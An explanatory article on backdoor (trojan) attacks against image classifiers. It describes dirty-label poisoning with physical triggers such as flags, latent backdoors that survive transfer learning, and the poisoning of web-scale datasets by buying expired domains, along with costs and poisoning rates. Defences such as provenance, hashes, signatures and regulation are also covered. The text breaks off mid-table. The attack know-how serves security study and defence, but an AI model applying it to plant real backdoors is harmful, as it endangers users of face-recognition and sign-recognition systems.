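# Input-agnostic backdoor attacks on image classifiers with physical triggers

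## What an input-agnostic backdoor is

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For an image classifier, the trigger is usually a small pattern or object, such as a coloured square in the corner of the picture or a flag sticker on a shirt. The classifier is about as accurate as one trained without a backdoor until the trigger appears in a picture, which it then assigns to a target class that the attacker chose beforehand. The backdoor is input-agnostic if a single trigger works on pictures of every class, so that the same sticker works on anyone's shirt.

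*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) planted such triggers in classifiers of handwritten digits and street signs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists this as the first backdoor poisoning attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Poisoning means tampering with training, and a poisoned image is a training image that the attacker added or altered to plant the backdoor.

### The classifier and its test

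A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, starts with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each made up of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The classifier uses a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn those 3,072 numbers into ten scores, one for each class. It then outputs the class with the highest score. Modern networks do the same on a larger scale. A face photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and a network can have millions of parameters. Below, $f(x)$ stands for the class that a classifier $f$ outputs for a picture $x$.

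Nobody sets those parameters by hand. The developer collects pictures with their correct labels, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's answers on those pictures come as close to the labels as it can get them. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, with $F_\Theta$ for the network under parameters $\Theta$, $x_i$ for the training pictures and $z_i$ for their labels, training looks for

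$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\Theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big),$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far an answer lies from the label. The labelled pictures are the only description of the task that the procedure ever gets. If some of them teach that a flag means one particular person, then that is part of the task.

A network can do well on its training images by memorising them, so developers test it on images held out of training. A customer would check a model trained by someone else the same way. Gu and colleagues imagine a user who has an outside company train a network and return its parameters, and who accepts them only if accuracy on her own held-out images reaches a threshold she set in advance.

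### The formal definition

Let $y$ be the correct class of a picture $x$, let $A$ be the act of adding the trigger, so that $A(x)$ is the same picture with the flag on the shirt, and let $t$ be the target class. An ideal input-agnostic backdoor satisfies two conditions:

$$f(x) = y \ \text{ for clean images } x, \qquad f(A(x)) = t \ \text{ for every } x.$$

The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden. The word "every" in the second makes the backdoor input-agnostic, because the right-hand side is $t$ whatever the picture originally showed.

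No real classifier meets either condition perfectly, so researchers measure how often each one holds. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as probabilities over the test set:

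$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(A(x)) = t].$$

The second formula can overstate a backdoor's effect because it counts test pictures that already belong to class $t$. A classifier with no backdoor would score about 10% with ten equally common classes, and below 1% with 170.

An attacker wants both numbers high, but the customer sees only the first, clean accuracy. It is an average over pictures without the trigger, and on those pictures the backdoored model behaves like a model without a backdoor. The two models differ on pictures of the form $A(x)$. The held-out set contains none of these, and enlarging it would not help because the added pictures would lack the trigger too. For Gu and colleagues, the attacker's first requirement is that the malicious parameters pass the customer's accuracy check, because the customer would otherwise reject the model immediately.

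Such a check does catch cruder kinds of poisoning. NIST notes that ordinary performance metrics usually expose availability poisoning, in which the attacker degrades the model on all inputs. A backdoor doesn't affect those metrics. A tester who knew the trigger could paste it onto a few dozen pictures and find the backdoor in minutes, but only the attacker knows the trigger, and it could be almost any object.

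Access to the training data is not enough to determine whether a model has a backdoor, either. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. For example, if one person in a face dataset happened to wear the same flag pin in every photograph, training without any attack might produce a model that relies on the pin and could look much like a backdoored one.

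### A flag on a shirt

In *Februus*, Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2020) built ten backdoored networks with five everyday-looking triggers to test a defence that cleans incoming pictures. One trigger was a small national flag on a T-shirt.

The face classifier in these experiments had to tell apart 170 people picked at random from VGGFace2, a public collection of face photographs. The researchers used transfer learning, which adapts a model trained for one task to another by retraining some of its layers. They took a network that already recognised faces and retrained its later layers on 48,498 pictures. For the attack, they added the trigger to some of those pictures and labelled each one as the target person, whoever it showed. This is called dirty-label poisoning because the labels are wrong, unlike in clean-label poisoning, where every label looks correct. The poisoning rate, the share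 of training images that are poisoned, was 10% in the main experiments, although Doan and colleagues report that 1% could be enough for complete success.

On 12,322 test pictures, the model without the backdoor reached a clean accuracy of 91.84% and the backdoored model 91.86%, a difference of two or three pictures. When the trigger was present, the backdoored model labelled 100% of the pictures as the target person. Doan and colleagues used both a facial tattoo and flags as triggers on this task, and do not state which produced these figures. They also trained a network on flags alone, one Vietnamese and one British, with both flags assigned to the same target person. Its clean accuracy was 91.87% and its attack success rate was again 100%, so the ambiguity makes little difference.

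The pattern was the same on the three other datasets, one of small pictures of animals and vehicles and two of traffic signs. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on each, and the backdoored networks scored 0.18 to 0.45 percentage points higher on clean pictures than the networks trained without poisoning. That gain is too small to credit to poisoning, since two training runs without it can easily differ by as much. Still, a customer who compared the two models on clean accuracy would, if anything, have picked the backdoored one.

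Doan and colleagues used software to stamp the flags onto the image files, in both the training and test pictures. The flags were therefore a digital trigger, although they depict something a person could wear. A physical trigger would be a flag that somebody actually wears and that the camera photographs along with the scene. Unlike a stamped flag, a worn flag can crease or be hidden behind an arm. The 100% result was measured on edited files, so whether a cloth flag works as well would have to be tested separately.

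### Which pictures a trigger works on

Gu and colleagues use a broader definition, which only requires that, whenever the trigger is present, the model returns some class $l(x)$ that differs from the honest model's answer. The attacker chooses the function $l$. It could swap two classes, or the attacker could accept any wrong answer, which makes the attack untargeted. Setting $l(x) = t$ for all pictures gives the input-agnostic backdoor with a fixed target defined above.

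An attacker may also want the trigger to work only for some people. A source-specific trigger, which some papers call a partial backdoor, should send a picture to $t$ only if its true class belongs to a chosen set $S$. This would make the backdoor harder to notice, because people outside $S$ could wear the flag without any odd result. Doan and colleagues tried this on the face classifier with 50 of the 170 people as sources. The trigger succeeded 97.95% of the time for those 50, but also in up to 17.7% of cases for people outside the set. Clean accuracy fell to 90.72%, about a point below that of the model without a backdoor. The network had partly learned the simpler rule of sending any picture with the flag to $t$. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that networks learn input-agnostic behaviour more easily than selective behaviour.

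Other backdoors vary the trigger from one input to the next. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* sorts the trigger patterns in the current literature into three groups: a localised patch, a fixed pattern blended into the whole image, and dynamic triggers, whose form depends on the input. Abbasi and colleagues describe a dynamic attack from 2020, in which Nguyen and Tran trained a second network to produce a separate trigger for each image. A trigger made for one image cannot be reused on another. In 2021, Nguyen and Tran followed this with WaNet, which warps the image very slightly, so the changed pixels depend on what the image shows.

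Such image-by-image triggers differ from source-specific ones, although both depend on the input. A source-specific trigger works only on images from certain classes. An image-by-image trigger may work on all classes, but the attacker has to compute a new pattern for each picture. This gets around defences that look for one common pattern, but it also makes the attack awkward to carry out with a real object such as a sticker, whose pattern is fixed. An input-agnostic trigger can be reused, so it is the natural choice for an attack in front of a camera.

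### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial patch

A sticker can also fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with. Small, computed changes to a picture can make such a classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples, and NIST classes their use as an evasion attack rather than a poisoning attack, which takes place during training. Many such attacks need a new computation for every picture, but *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single, almost invisible pattern makes a network misclassify most of the natural images it is added to. However, the pattern covers the entire image, so nobody could wear it, and it does not let the attacker choose which class the network predicts.

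Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, removed both limits. They computed a round, garish patch that one can print and lay next to any object. Their objective looks for the patch $p$ that makes the target class $t$ as likely as possible on average,

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,r}\big[\log \Pr(t \mid A(p, x, l, r))\big],$$

where the average runs over many pictures $x$, many positions $l$ in the picture, and many rotations and sizes $r$. Averaging over pictures is what makes the patch indifferent to the scene. In their demonstration a network called VGG16 saw a table with a banana on it and answered "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99%. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, worked far less well than the patch. Brown and colleagues believe that the patch exploits the way classifiers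 learn: each training picture has a single label, so the network learns to name the most conspicuous thing in view, and the patch is more conspicuous to it than any real object.

Both attackers want $f(A(x)) = t$ for any image $x$. A patch attacker computes a patch for a network whose parameters are already fixed, while a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger first and lets training fit the parameters to it.

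The most obvious practical difference between a patch and a backdoor trigger is appearance. A patch's appearance comes from a calculation, within limits the attacker sets, whereas the attacker can choose any design for a trigger. This contrast was sharper in 2017 than it is now. Doan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, trained an image generator on photographs of flowers and searched its output for flowers that fool a network with no backdoor. They report four examples on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and each made the network assign between 94% and just over 95% of 50,000 test pictures to the chosen class. On a face classifier, placing the best flower in the corner of the picture caused 97.28% of the test photographs to be identified as Barack Obama. The researchers also printed their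 flowers and filmed them with a phone, and more than 90% of the frames fooled the network. In a survey of 250 people, the flowers got a naturalness score of 90%, against 12% for patches of the Brown type.

A patch attacker can now use an inconspicuous patch, but few such patches work. When Doan, Xue and colleagues put randomly chosen flowers on the face pictures, the error rate rose only from 5.26% to 6.02%, so flowers that succeed are rare. Natural-looking patches also had to be large, and worked well only when they covered more than about a tenth of the image.

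A patch also depends partly on the network for which the attacker computed it. Flower patches that Doan, Xue and colleagues found on one accurate network caused errors on others more than 60% of the time, but a flower from a weaker network caused errors on a stronger one only 36% of the time. These figures count any wrong answer as a success. A backdoor trigger has no such effect on networks without the backdoor.

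The patch attacker's big advantage is that she doesn't have to interfere with training, so she leaves no trace in the model and can attack a system already in use. A backdoor attacker must first get access to the training data, the training run or the finished model, and risks being discovered in the process. If she succeeds, the backdoor may be more durable than the patch. Gu and colleagues regard adversarial examples as bugs in models that haven't been tampered with, which better methods might eventually fix. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even then, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of their inputs and treat inputs with those properties differently.

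## How an attacker reaches the training data or the model

A backdoor attacker needs access during training, to plant the backdoor, and again when the model is in use, to put the trigger in front of the camera. NIST notes that no other attack in the literature requires control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. Showing the trigger is easy if it is a sticker that anyone can wear. Gaining access to the training process is harder, and how hard depends on who trains the model and where the images come from.

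### Outsourced training

Training a large network can take weeks on many graphics processors, so developers often rent the machines or hire someone to do all the training. Gu and colleagues illustrate the demand with the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors, which rose to $144 an hour, the highest it could go, two days before the deadline of a large machine-learning conference in 2017.

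Their threat model, which sets out what the attacker can and cannot do, has two scenarios. In the outsourcing scenario, a customer sends a trainer her training pictures and the design of the network, meaning the number, size and type of its layers. The trainer returns the parameters $\Theta'$, and the customer runs the accuracy test described earlier on her held-out pictures $D_{\text{valid}}$. She accepts the model only if

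$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{\text{valid}}) \ge a^*,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the accuracy and $a^*$ is her threshold. She might base $a^*$ on her knowledge of the task, on a simpler model that she trained herself, or on the service contract.

A dishonest trainer controls almost the entire training process. He can add poisoned images, change labels, alter the training procedure, or set the parameters by hand. He cannot see the customer's held-out images or change the network's architecture. The fixed architecture rules out the simplest backdoor, a second small network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, because the customer would notice the extra parts. The backdoor has to fit into the parameters of the network she ordered, and Gu and colleagues showed experimentally that this is possible.

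NIST's 2025 taxonomy includes architectural backdoors, in which the attacker changes the structure of the network itself, and says this could happen when a cloud service does the training. It also lists control of the source code as a way to plant a backdoor, for example by changing a software library that the training program uses. A customer who checked her own training images after either attack would find nothing wrong with them, and the same is true if the trainer poisoned only his copy. Her only real check is to test the model's accuracy, and backdoored models are designed to pass that test.

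The attacker's difficulty is commercial rather than technical. He has to be the contractor, work for it or break into it.

### A downloaded model

In Gu and colleagues' other scenario, the user downloads a trained model from a public repository and adapts it to her own task with transfer learning. The attacker controls the published parameters, but he has no access to the user's images and cannot control how she retrains the model. But he doesn't need her to hire him, and one poisoned model can reach many users.

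The user can test the downloaded model on the repository's public test pictures or on her own, neither of which contains the trigger. She can also compare cryptographic hashes to check that she received the file the publisher released. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and practically any change to the file changes it.

In 2017 many users evidently skipped that comparison. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained models, which had 39 models. They found 22 linked model pages that listed no hash. For one popular model, the listed hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. They suspected that the owner had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, but an attacker replacing the file would have caused the same mismatch.

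Developers no longer rely on the Model Zoo, but they still build on models that strangers upload. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) names the platform Hugging Face as a possible entry point for a new attack on such models. Different graphics processors round numbers slightly differently, and the researchers altered image classifiers so that these tiny differences changed the answer for a chosen picture. The same file then classified the picture correctly on one processor and wrongly on another. This worked in more than 90% of attempts for nearly all pairs of processors, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The attack has no trigger object and works only on a few pictures selected in advance, so it is not an input-agnostic backdoor. It still weakens the acceptance test further, because a model that passes on one machine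 can misclassify the chosen pictures on a machine with a different processor.

### When a backdoor survives transfer learning

An image network processes a picture in layers. The earlier layers pick out shapes and colours, and the last few turn these into class scores. In transfer learning, the user typically freezes the earlier layers, leaving their parameters unchanged, and retrains only the last ones on her own pictures. Retraining is likely to remove any part of a backdoor in those last layers, but any part in the frozen layers stays.

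Gu and colleagues tested this with traffic signs. They planted a backdoor in a network that sorted U.S. signs into three groups. Then, acting as an unsuspecting user, they froze the layers that detect shapes and retrained the rest from scratch on clean pictures of five groups of Swedish signs. For comparison, they did the same with a U.S. network that had no backdoor.

| Network after retraining on Swedish signs | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
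|---|---|---|
| From the honest U.S. network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored U.S. network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From a strengthened version of the backdoored network | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived, but in a weaker form. The plain version lost about 13 points of accuracy when the trigger appeared. The researchers also made a strengthened version by amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger. The average loss of 25% in their summary comes from this version, which scored 45.1% on pictures with the trigger, compared with 70.2% for the honestly trained network. Strengthening also made the backdoor easier to catch, because accuracy on clean pictures fell more than four points below that of the honestly trained network. A user who required 70% accuracy on clean pictures would have rejected the strengthened model and accepted the plain one.

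Gu and colleagues had trained the U.S. network to give signs with the trigger a random wrong label, so the backdoor in this test had no target class. In the Swedish network, the trigger made mistakes more common. A backdoor with a target class would probably have lost it in the retraining. The neurons that had responded to the trigger in the U.S. network still did so in the Swedish one, but the new last layers were trained only on images without the trigger, so nothing tied those neurons to any particular class. A backdoor that loses its target class is of little use to an attacker who wants a camera to mistake him for one specific employee.

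Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, found a way around this, which they called a latent backdoor. Their attacker aims at a class that the downloaded model does not have yet. For example, the model might recognise celebrities but not Elon Musk, and a company might later add Musk when it adapts the model to its own staff. The attacker ties the trigger to the way the frozen layers represent the target person and leaves the last layers alone. Write the adapted network as $f(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ stands for the frozen layers and $h$ for the retrained ones. The attacker adjusts $g$ in advance so that, for any picture $x$ with the trigger and any ordinary picture $x_t$ of the target person,

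$$g(A(x)) \approx g(x_t).$$

The company trains $h$ to output $t$ for the input $g(x_t)$. A triggered picture gives $h$ almost the same input, so the network will very probably output $t$ for that picture too. The company's clean training thus completes the backdoor. Before this training, nobody could find the backdoor by testing the downloaded model's outputs, because the target class is not among them.

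Yao and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. The attack success rate was 96.6% for the digits and 100% for the other three. On clean pictures, the adapted networks were slightly more accurate than networks adapted from a model without the backdoor for every task except faces, where they scored 91.8% compared with 97.4%. That 5.6-point gap is large, although Yao and colleagues call the accuracies comparable. It would have alerted a user who had a model without the backdoor to compare with, but most users don't have one.

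The attacker needed at most 50 pictures of the target and no access to the user's pictures or training. With one picture, the average success rate was 92.4% for faces but only 46.6% for digits. In a more realistic test, the researchers photographed American stop signs with smartphones and used these photographs as the pictures of the target. The backdoor then worked every time, but its trigger was still digital, a small square that software added to the image files.

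The attacker also had to compute the pattern on that square, because randomly chosen patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time in the traffic-sign test. An attacker who wanted to use an ordinary flag as the trigger could not have relied on this method, at least in its 2019 form.

The other weakness is that the attacker has to guess which layers the user will freeze. He can improve his chances by recommending which ones to freeze in the model's instructions, as honest publishers do. In the face experiment, the backdoor was in the 14th of 16 layers, and the attack success rate fell to 0% when the user retrained any layer before that one. But retraining more layers takes more pictures, and the network became less accurate when the number of pictures stayed the same. People use transfer learning mainly because they have few pictures, so the users who most need this defense would have trouble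 retraining the extra layers without losing accuracy.

### Insiders and paid labellers

A firm that trains its own network from scratch avoids contractors and downloaded models, but many people still handle its data. An attacker among its employees, data suppliers or crowdworkers (people paid small sums online to label pictures) controls only part of the training set and cannot change the training process or edit the parameters directly.

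An attacker's options depend on his job. An employee who maintains the dataset can add a picture of a stranger wearing the trigger under the target person's name. A crowdworker who only labels pictures can mislabel them but cannot add the trigger, so she has to find pictures that already contain it. Someone who supplies photographs for others to label can include the trigger but cannot choose the labels, which limits him to clean-label poisoning. NIST considers clean-label poisoning a more realistic threat than poisoning with wrong labels, but says it typically takes more poisoned images.

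A victim who has all the training pictures can check far more than one who receives a finished model. In the face experiments of Doan and colleagues, poisoning 1% of the training set could be enough. That was about 485 pictures, each labelled with the wrong name. Anyone who opened one and knew the person would see the error, but the pictures may never be opened, and a single error looks like careless labelling.

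People also miss careful edits. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) blended brand logos into ordinary photographs and asked participants to judge whether pictures were suitable for training. Each participant saw 25 altered pictures and 25 originals. Both the participants and the AI model GPT-4o detected few of the altered pictures, although they easily spotted logos simply pasted in. The attack targeted an image generator and used no trigger, so it does not measure how well a backdoor works. But a logo is about as conspicuous as a flag sticker, so the result suggests that inspecting the pictures is weak protection if the labels are also correct.

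### Pictures collected from the web

The largest image collections contain hundreds of millions or billions of pictures, too many for anyone to look through. Their publishers usually distribute a list of web addresses, with a caption for each, instead of the pictures themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user then downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later.

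Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the picture at a listed web address may have changed by the time someone downloads it. Domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, someone else can lease the name and put any picture at the old address. For each of ten collections they studied, controlling at least 0.01% of the pictures would have cost no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which has about 408 million pictures, 0.01% is about 40,000 pictures.

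Three of the ten were older sets of face photographs labeled with people's names. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.17% of VGG Face, 0.32% of PubFig and 0.61% of FaceScrub. Older lists contain more abandoned addresses, but an attacker with $1,000 could also have controlled 0.1% of another collection, COYO-700M, on the day it appeared in August 2022.

The attacker cannot edit the captions, which are part of the published list, but he can create mislabelled examples by putting new pictures under the old captions. He reaches only the people who download the list after he takes over the addresses. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains from each collection, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

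It is less certain whether this access is enough to plant an input-agnostic backdoor. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a model to match images with captions. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of cases. But this was targeted poisoning, which affects particular images that the attacker knows in advance, while a trigger has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Earlier work planted backdoors by poisoning very small shares of such data, but the datasets held only about 3 million images and the attacker could write the captions. Planting a trigger backdoor through the web therefore looks plausible, although Carlini and colleagues did not test it from end to end.

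Newer work gives little reason to think that larger collections are safer. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes an attack on the same type of model through the captions instead of the pictures. At a fixed poisoning rate, a larger dataset contains more poisoned samples, and the attack's success rose quickly with dataset size before levelling off. This fits the view that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the dataset. If so, adding clean pictures would do little to weaken an attack.

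*TraceGuard* (2026) still cites the study by Carlini and colleagues for a practical way to poison training data. The paper proposes a filter that compares picture-caption pairs across the whole collection, since a poisoned pair can look plausible on its own.

### The record of real attacks

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a trigger backdoor that an attacker planted in a deployed vision system. The known examples come from researchers.

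Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used their attack by searching for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed since the dataset's list came out. In Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million pictures, they checked every domain with more than ten pictures. Only one had changed in both ways, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no suspicious domain in LAION-400M either, but they could inspect only a sample of its millions of domains with changed pictures.

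The real attacks on face recognition that NIST describes did not involve tampering with the training. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to get past its checks using masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. According to U.S. prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

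These cases suggest that the record is empty partly because criminals have had cheaper methods. Victims may also have missed attacks, since a single wrong identification looks like the errors that every such system makes. The lack of cases is therefore some evidence that these attacks are rare, but much weaker evidence than it would be for an attack that shuts a system down.

### Closing the routes

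The main defence against poisoned data is provenance, a record of where each picture came from, who labelled it and whether anyone has changed it since. NIST recommends provenance records, access controls and data checks against targeted poisoning, and these measures also make a backdoor harder to plant. They work best against insiders, because a record of who added each picture limits what one person can do unnoticed.

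A publisher that distributes a dataset as a list of web addresses can store a hash of each image when collecting it, and users can discard any image that no longer matches its hash. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six datasets added such hashes. Three large datasets released after the Carlini paper first appeared still had none.

The check can also discard many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, though websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. Looser hashes tolerate small changes, but attackers can craft pictures to fool them. A hash also can't detect pictures that were poisoned before the publisher collected them, because it only verifies that a picture is the one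 the publisher collected.

Gu and colleagues recommended in 2017 that model repositories require digital signatures, which let a user verify who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an outsider from swapping the file. A dishonest publisher can still sign a backdoored model, although the signature identifies who is responsible.

Training a model in-house from scratch avoids attacks through a contractor or a downloaded model, but people turn to these because they lack the computing power or data to train their own. Retraining all the layers of a downloaded model requires less of both, and it stopped the latent backdoor in tests by Yao and colleagues. Neither method helps if the training pictures are poisoned. A user who can do neither has to search the finished model for a backdoor, which a later section covers.

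### What standards and laws ask for

NIST's taxonomy, last updated in March 2025, is non-binding guidance. It gives developers a common vocabulary for attacks and a list of defences, with a warning that most of the defences are supported by experiments rather than proofs and may fail against new attacks.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* text, these systems need measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data and on "pre-trained components used in training". This wording directly covers poisoned pictures and downloaded models. It applies less clearly to a dishonest contractor, because the paragraph opens with a duty to resist "unauthorised third parties", and the customer has authorised the contractor to train the model.

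The article does not prescribe hashes, signatures or any particular test. It requires providers to declare their system's accuracy, but a backdoor barely changes that figure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2024) compares these provisions with machine-learning research and identifies shortcomings that technical standards would have to address.

These duties also do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including remote biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

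Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to a car's sign-recognition camera. In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it, and Article 2(2) of the Act leaves AI in such vehicles to this type-approval law. Articles 107 and 109 require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules for AI safety components. Until those rules exist, carmakers must follow the general cybersecurity rules for vehicles, chiefly UN Regulation No. 155.

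## How poisoned training ties the trigger to the target class

The victim creates the backdoor by training the network on a dataset that includes the poisoned images. In dirty-label poisoning, each poisoned image contains the trigger and has the label $t$, regardless of what the image shows. The training procedure cannot distinguish these labels from correct ones, so it fits the network to both.

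### The poisoning objective

Let the training set have $n$ pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and let $P$ be the set of pictures that the attacker poisons. In the version of the attack that Doan and colleagues describe, the poisoned pictures replace their originals. Training then looks for the parameters $\Theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{i \notin P} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{i \in P} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(A(x_i)),\, t\big)\Big].$$

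The first sum is the clean loss. Training without poisoning minimises the same sum over all $n$ pictures, so the poisoned network still reaches about its normal accuracy on clean pictures. The second sum is the loss on the poisoned images, which is small only if the network outputs $t$ for pictures with the trigger. The attacker needs no extra term to keep the backdoor hidden, because the first sum already penalises wrong answers on clean pictures.

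At a poisoning rate of 1%, the second sum has only one term for every 99 in the first. It still matters a great deal, because the loss on a picture grows with the network's error, and a network that has learned only the clean task makes large errors on the poisoned pictures.

### A worked example with class scores

Suppose a classifier knows three people, Ana, Ben and the target, and gives a photo of Ana the scores 9, 2 and 1. Networks usually turn scores $s_c$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

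$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

which here gives Ana 99.9% and the target 0.03%. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the class on the label. If the label is Ana, the loss is about 0.00125. If an attacker has relabelled the photo as the target, the loss is 8.0, which is about 6,400 times as large. With one such picture for every 99 clean ones, the poisoned picture would account for more than 98% of the total loss. Training could then improve the total very little except by fitting the poisoned pictures.

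Now suppose training has made the trigger add 10 points to the target's score. When Ana puts on the flag, the scores become 9, 2 and 11, and the classifier gives the target a probability of about 88%. If the trigger is only half as strong, say because a fold hides part of the flag, it adds 5 points. The target's score is then 6, and the classifier still recognizes Ana, with a probability of about 95%.

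The trigger has to overcome the margin, which is the lead of the best other class over the target. For this photo it is $9 - 1 = 8$. If the trigger adds $\Delta$ points to the target's score and leaves the other scores alone, the backdoor works on a picture $x$ when

$$\Delta > m(x), \qquad m(x) = \max_{c \neq t} s_c(x) - s_t(x).$$

The trigger works on every input only if $\Delta$ is larger than the largest margin of any picture. For example, a trigger with $\Delta = 10$ would fail on a very clear photo of Ana with a margin of 12. In this simple model, the attack success rate is the share of test pictures whose margin is smaller than $\Delta$.

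Training keeps strengthening the trigger after the target class narrowly wins, because the loss on the poisoned picture is still much higher than on the clean one. When the target's probability is 88%, the poisoned picture's loss is 0.127, about a hundred times the clean picture's. The extra strength helps the trigger work on new pictures where the correct class leads by a larger margin, which probably helps to explain why Doan and colleagues measured success rates of 100% on pictures the network had never seen.

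In a real network, the amount a trigger adds to the target class's score varies from picture to picture. An object that covers part of the face can also lower the correct class's score, so sunglasses may need to add fewer points to the target class than a flag on the shirt.

### Why one trigger works on every input

In the poisoned images the faces vary, while the trigger and the label stay the same. To see what this does to the network, imagine that one of its internal features, $\tau(x)$, equals 1 when the flag is in view and 0 otherwise, and that it adds $w\,\tau(x)$ to the target's score. Training changes $w$ according to the slope of the loss. For a picture with label $z$, this slope is

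$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \tau(x)\,\big(p_t - \mathbf{1}[z = t]\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z = t]$ is 1 if the label is $t$ and 0 otherwise. For a poisoned picture the slope is $-(1 - p_t)$, so training raises $w$, and by more when the network is still far from answering $t$. For a clean picture without a flag, $\tau(x) = 0$ and the slope is zero. Every poisoned picture therefore pushes $w$ up, and no flagless picture pushes it down.

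Training pushes the features of Ana's face toward both $t$ and her correct label. The face dataset of Doan and colleagues has an average of about 285 training pictures for each of its 170 people. At a poisoning rate of 1%, about three of Ana's pictures would be labeled $t$, while about 282 would still be labeled Ana. Only the flag reliably predicts $t$ in all the poisoned pictures.

The trigger works on new pictures, which it wouldn't do if the network had fit the poisoned pictures by memorising each one separately.

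Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, measured how the trigger's effect grows with the number of poisoned training pictures. They put a red square on 1% of the 50,000 small training pictures in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and labelled those pictures as the target class. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the pictures, so the number of poisoned pictures varied between networks. Networks trained on more poisoned pictures favoured the target class more strongly when the square was present, but the number made no difference to their output on clean pictures.

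This growth levels off. In one of their tests with a 5% poisoning rate, networks trained on random halves of the data showed no further gain from additional poisoned pictures. The slope formula predicts this, since $1 - p_t$ approaches zero once the network predicts $t$ with high confidence.

### Why a trigger is hard to confine

Doan and colleagues' source-specific trigger was meant to work only on pictures of 50 people. It succeeded 97.95% of the time on those people but also worked on up to 17.7% of pictures of the others, probably because of the same mechanism.

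A flag that adds a fixed amount to the target's score raises that score for anyone who wears it. A source-specific backdoor must raise the score a lot for 50 people and only a little for the other 120, so the network has to learn a combination of flag and face. If only the 50 appear with the flag in the training data, the poisoned pictures do not force the network to learn this combination, because the rule "a flag means the target" fits the data just as well as "a flag on one of these 50 means the target".

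The network's behavior fell between these two rules. A network that had learned only the simple rule would have misidentified almost everyone with a flag, so this one had learned much of the selective rule too. The remaining unintended misidentifications could still expose the backdoor.

### How many poisoned images an attack needs

Published poisoning rates differ by a factor of about a thousand. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used a collection of about 600,000 face pictures and needed only 57 poisoned ones for a sunglasses trigger. Doan and colleagues poisoned 10% of their training set in their main experiments.

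These rates are shares of the whole training set. It also helps to know the poisoned share of the target class, where poisoned pictures are mixed with genuine ones. The fourth column below estimates that share from average class sizes.

| Study | Poisoned pictures | Share of all pictures | Share of pictures labelled $t$ | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 1,283 people | 57 | 0.01% | about 11% | success above 90% |
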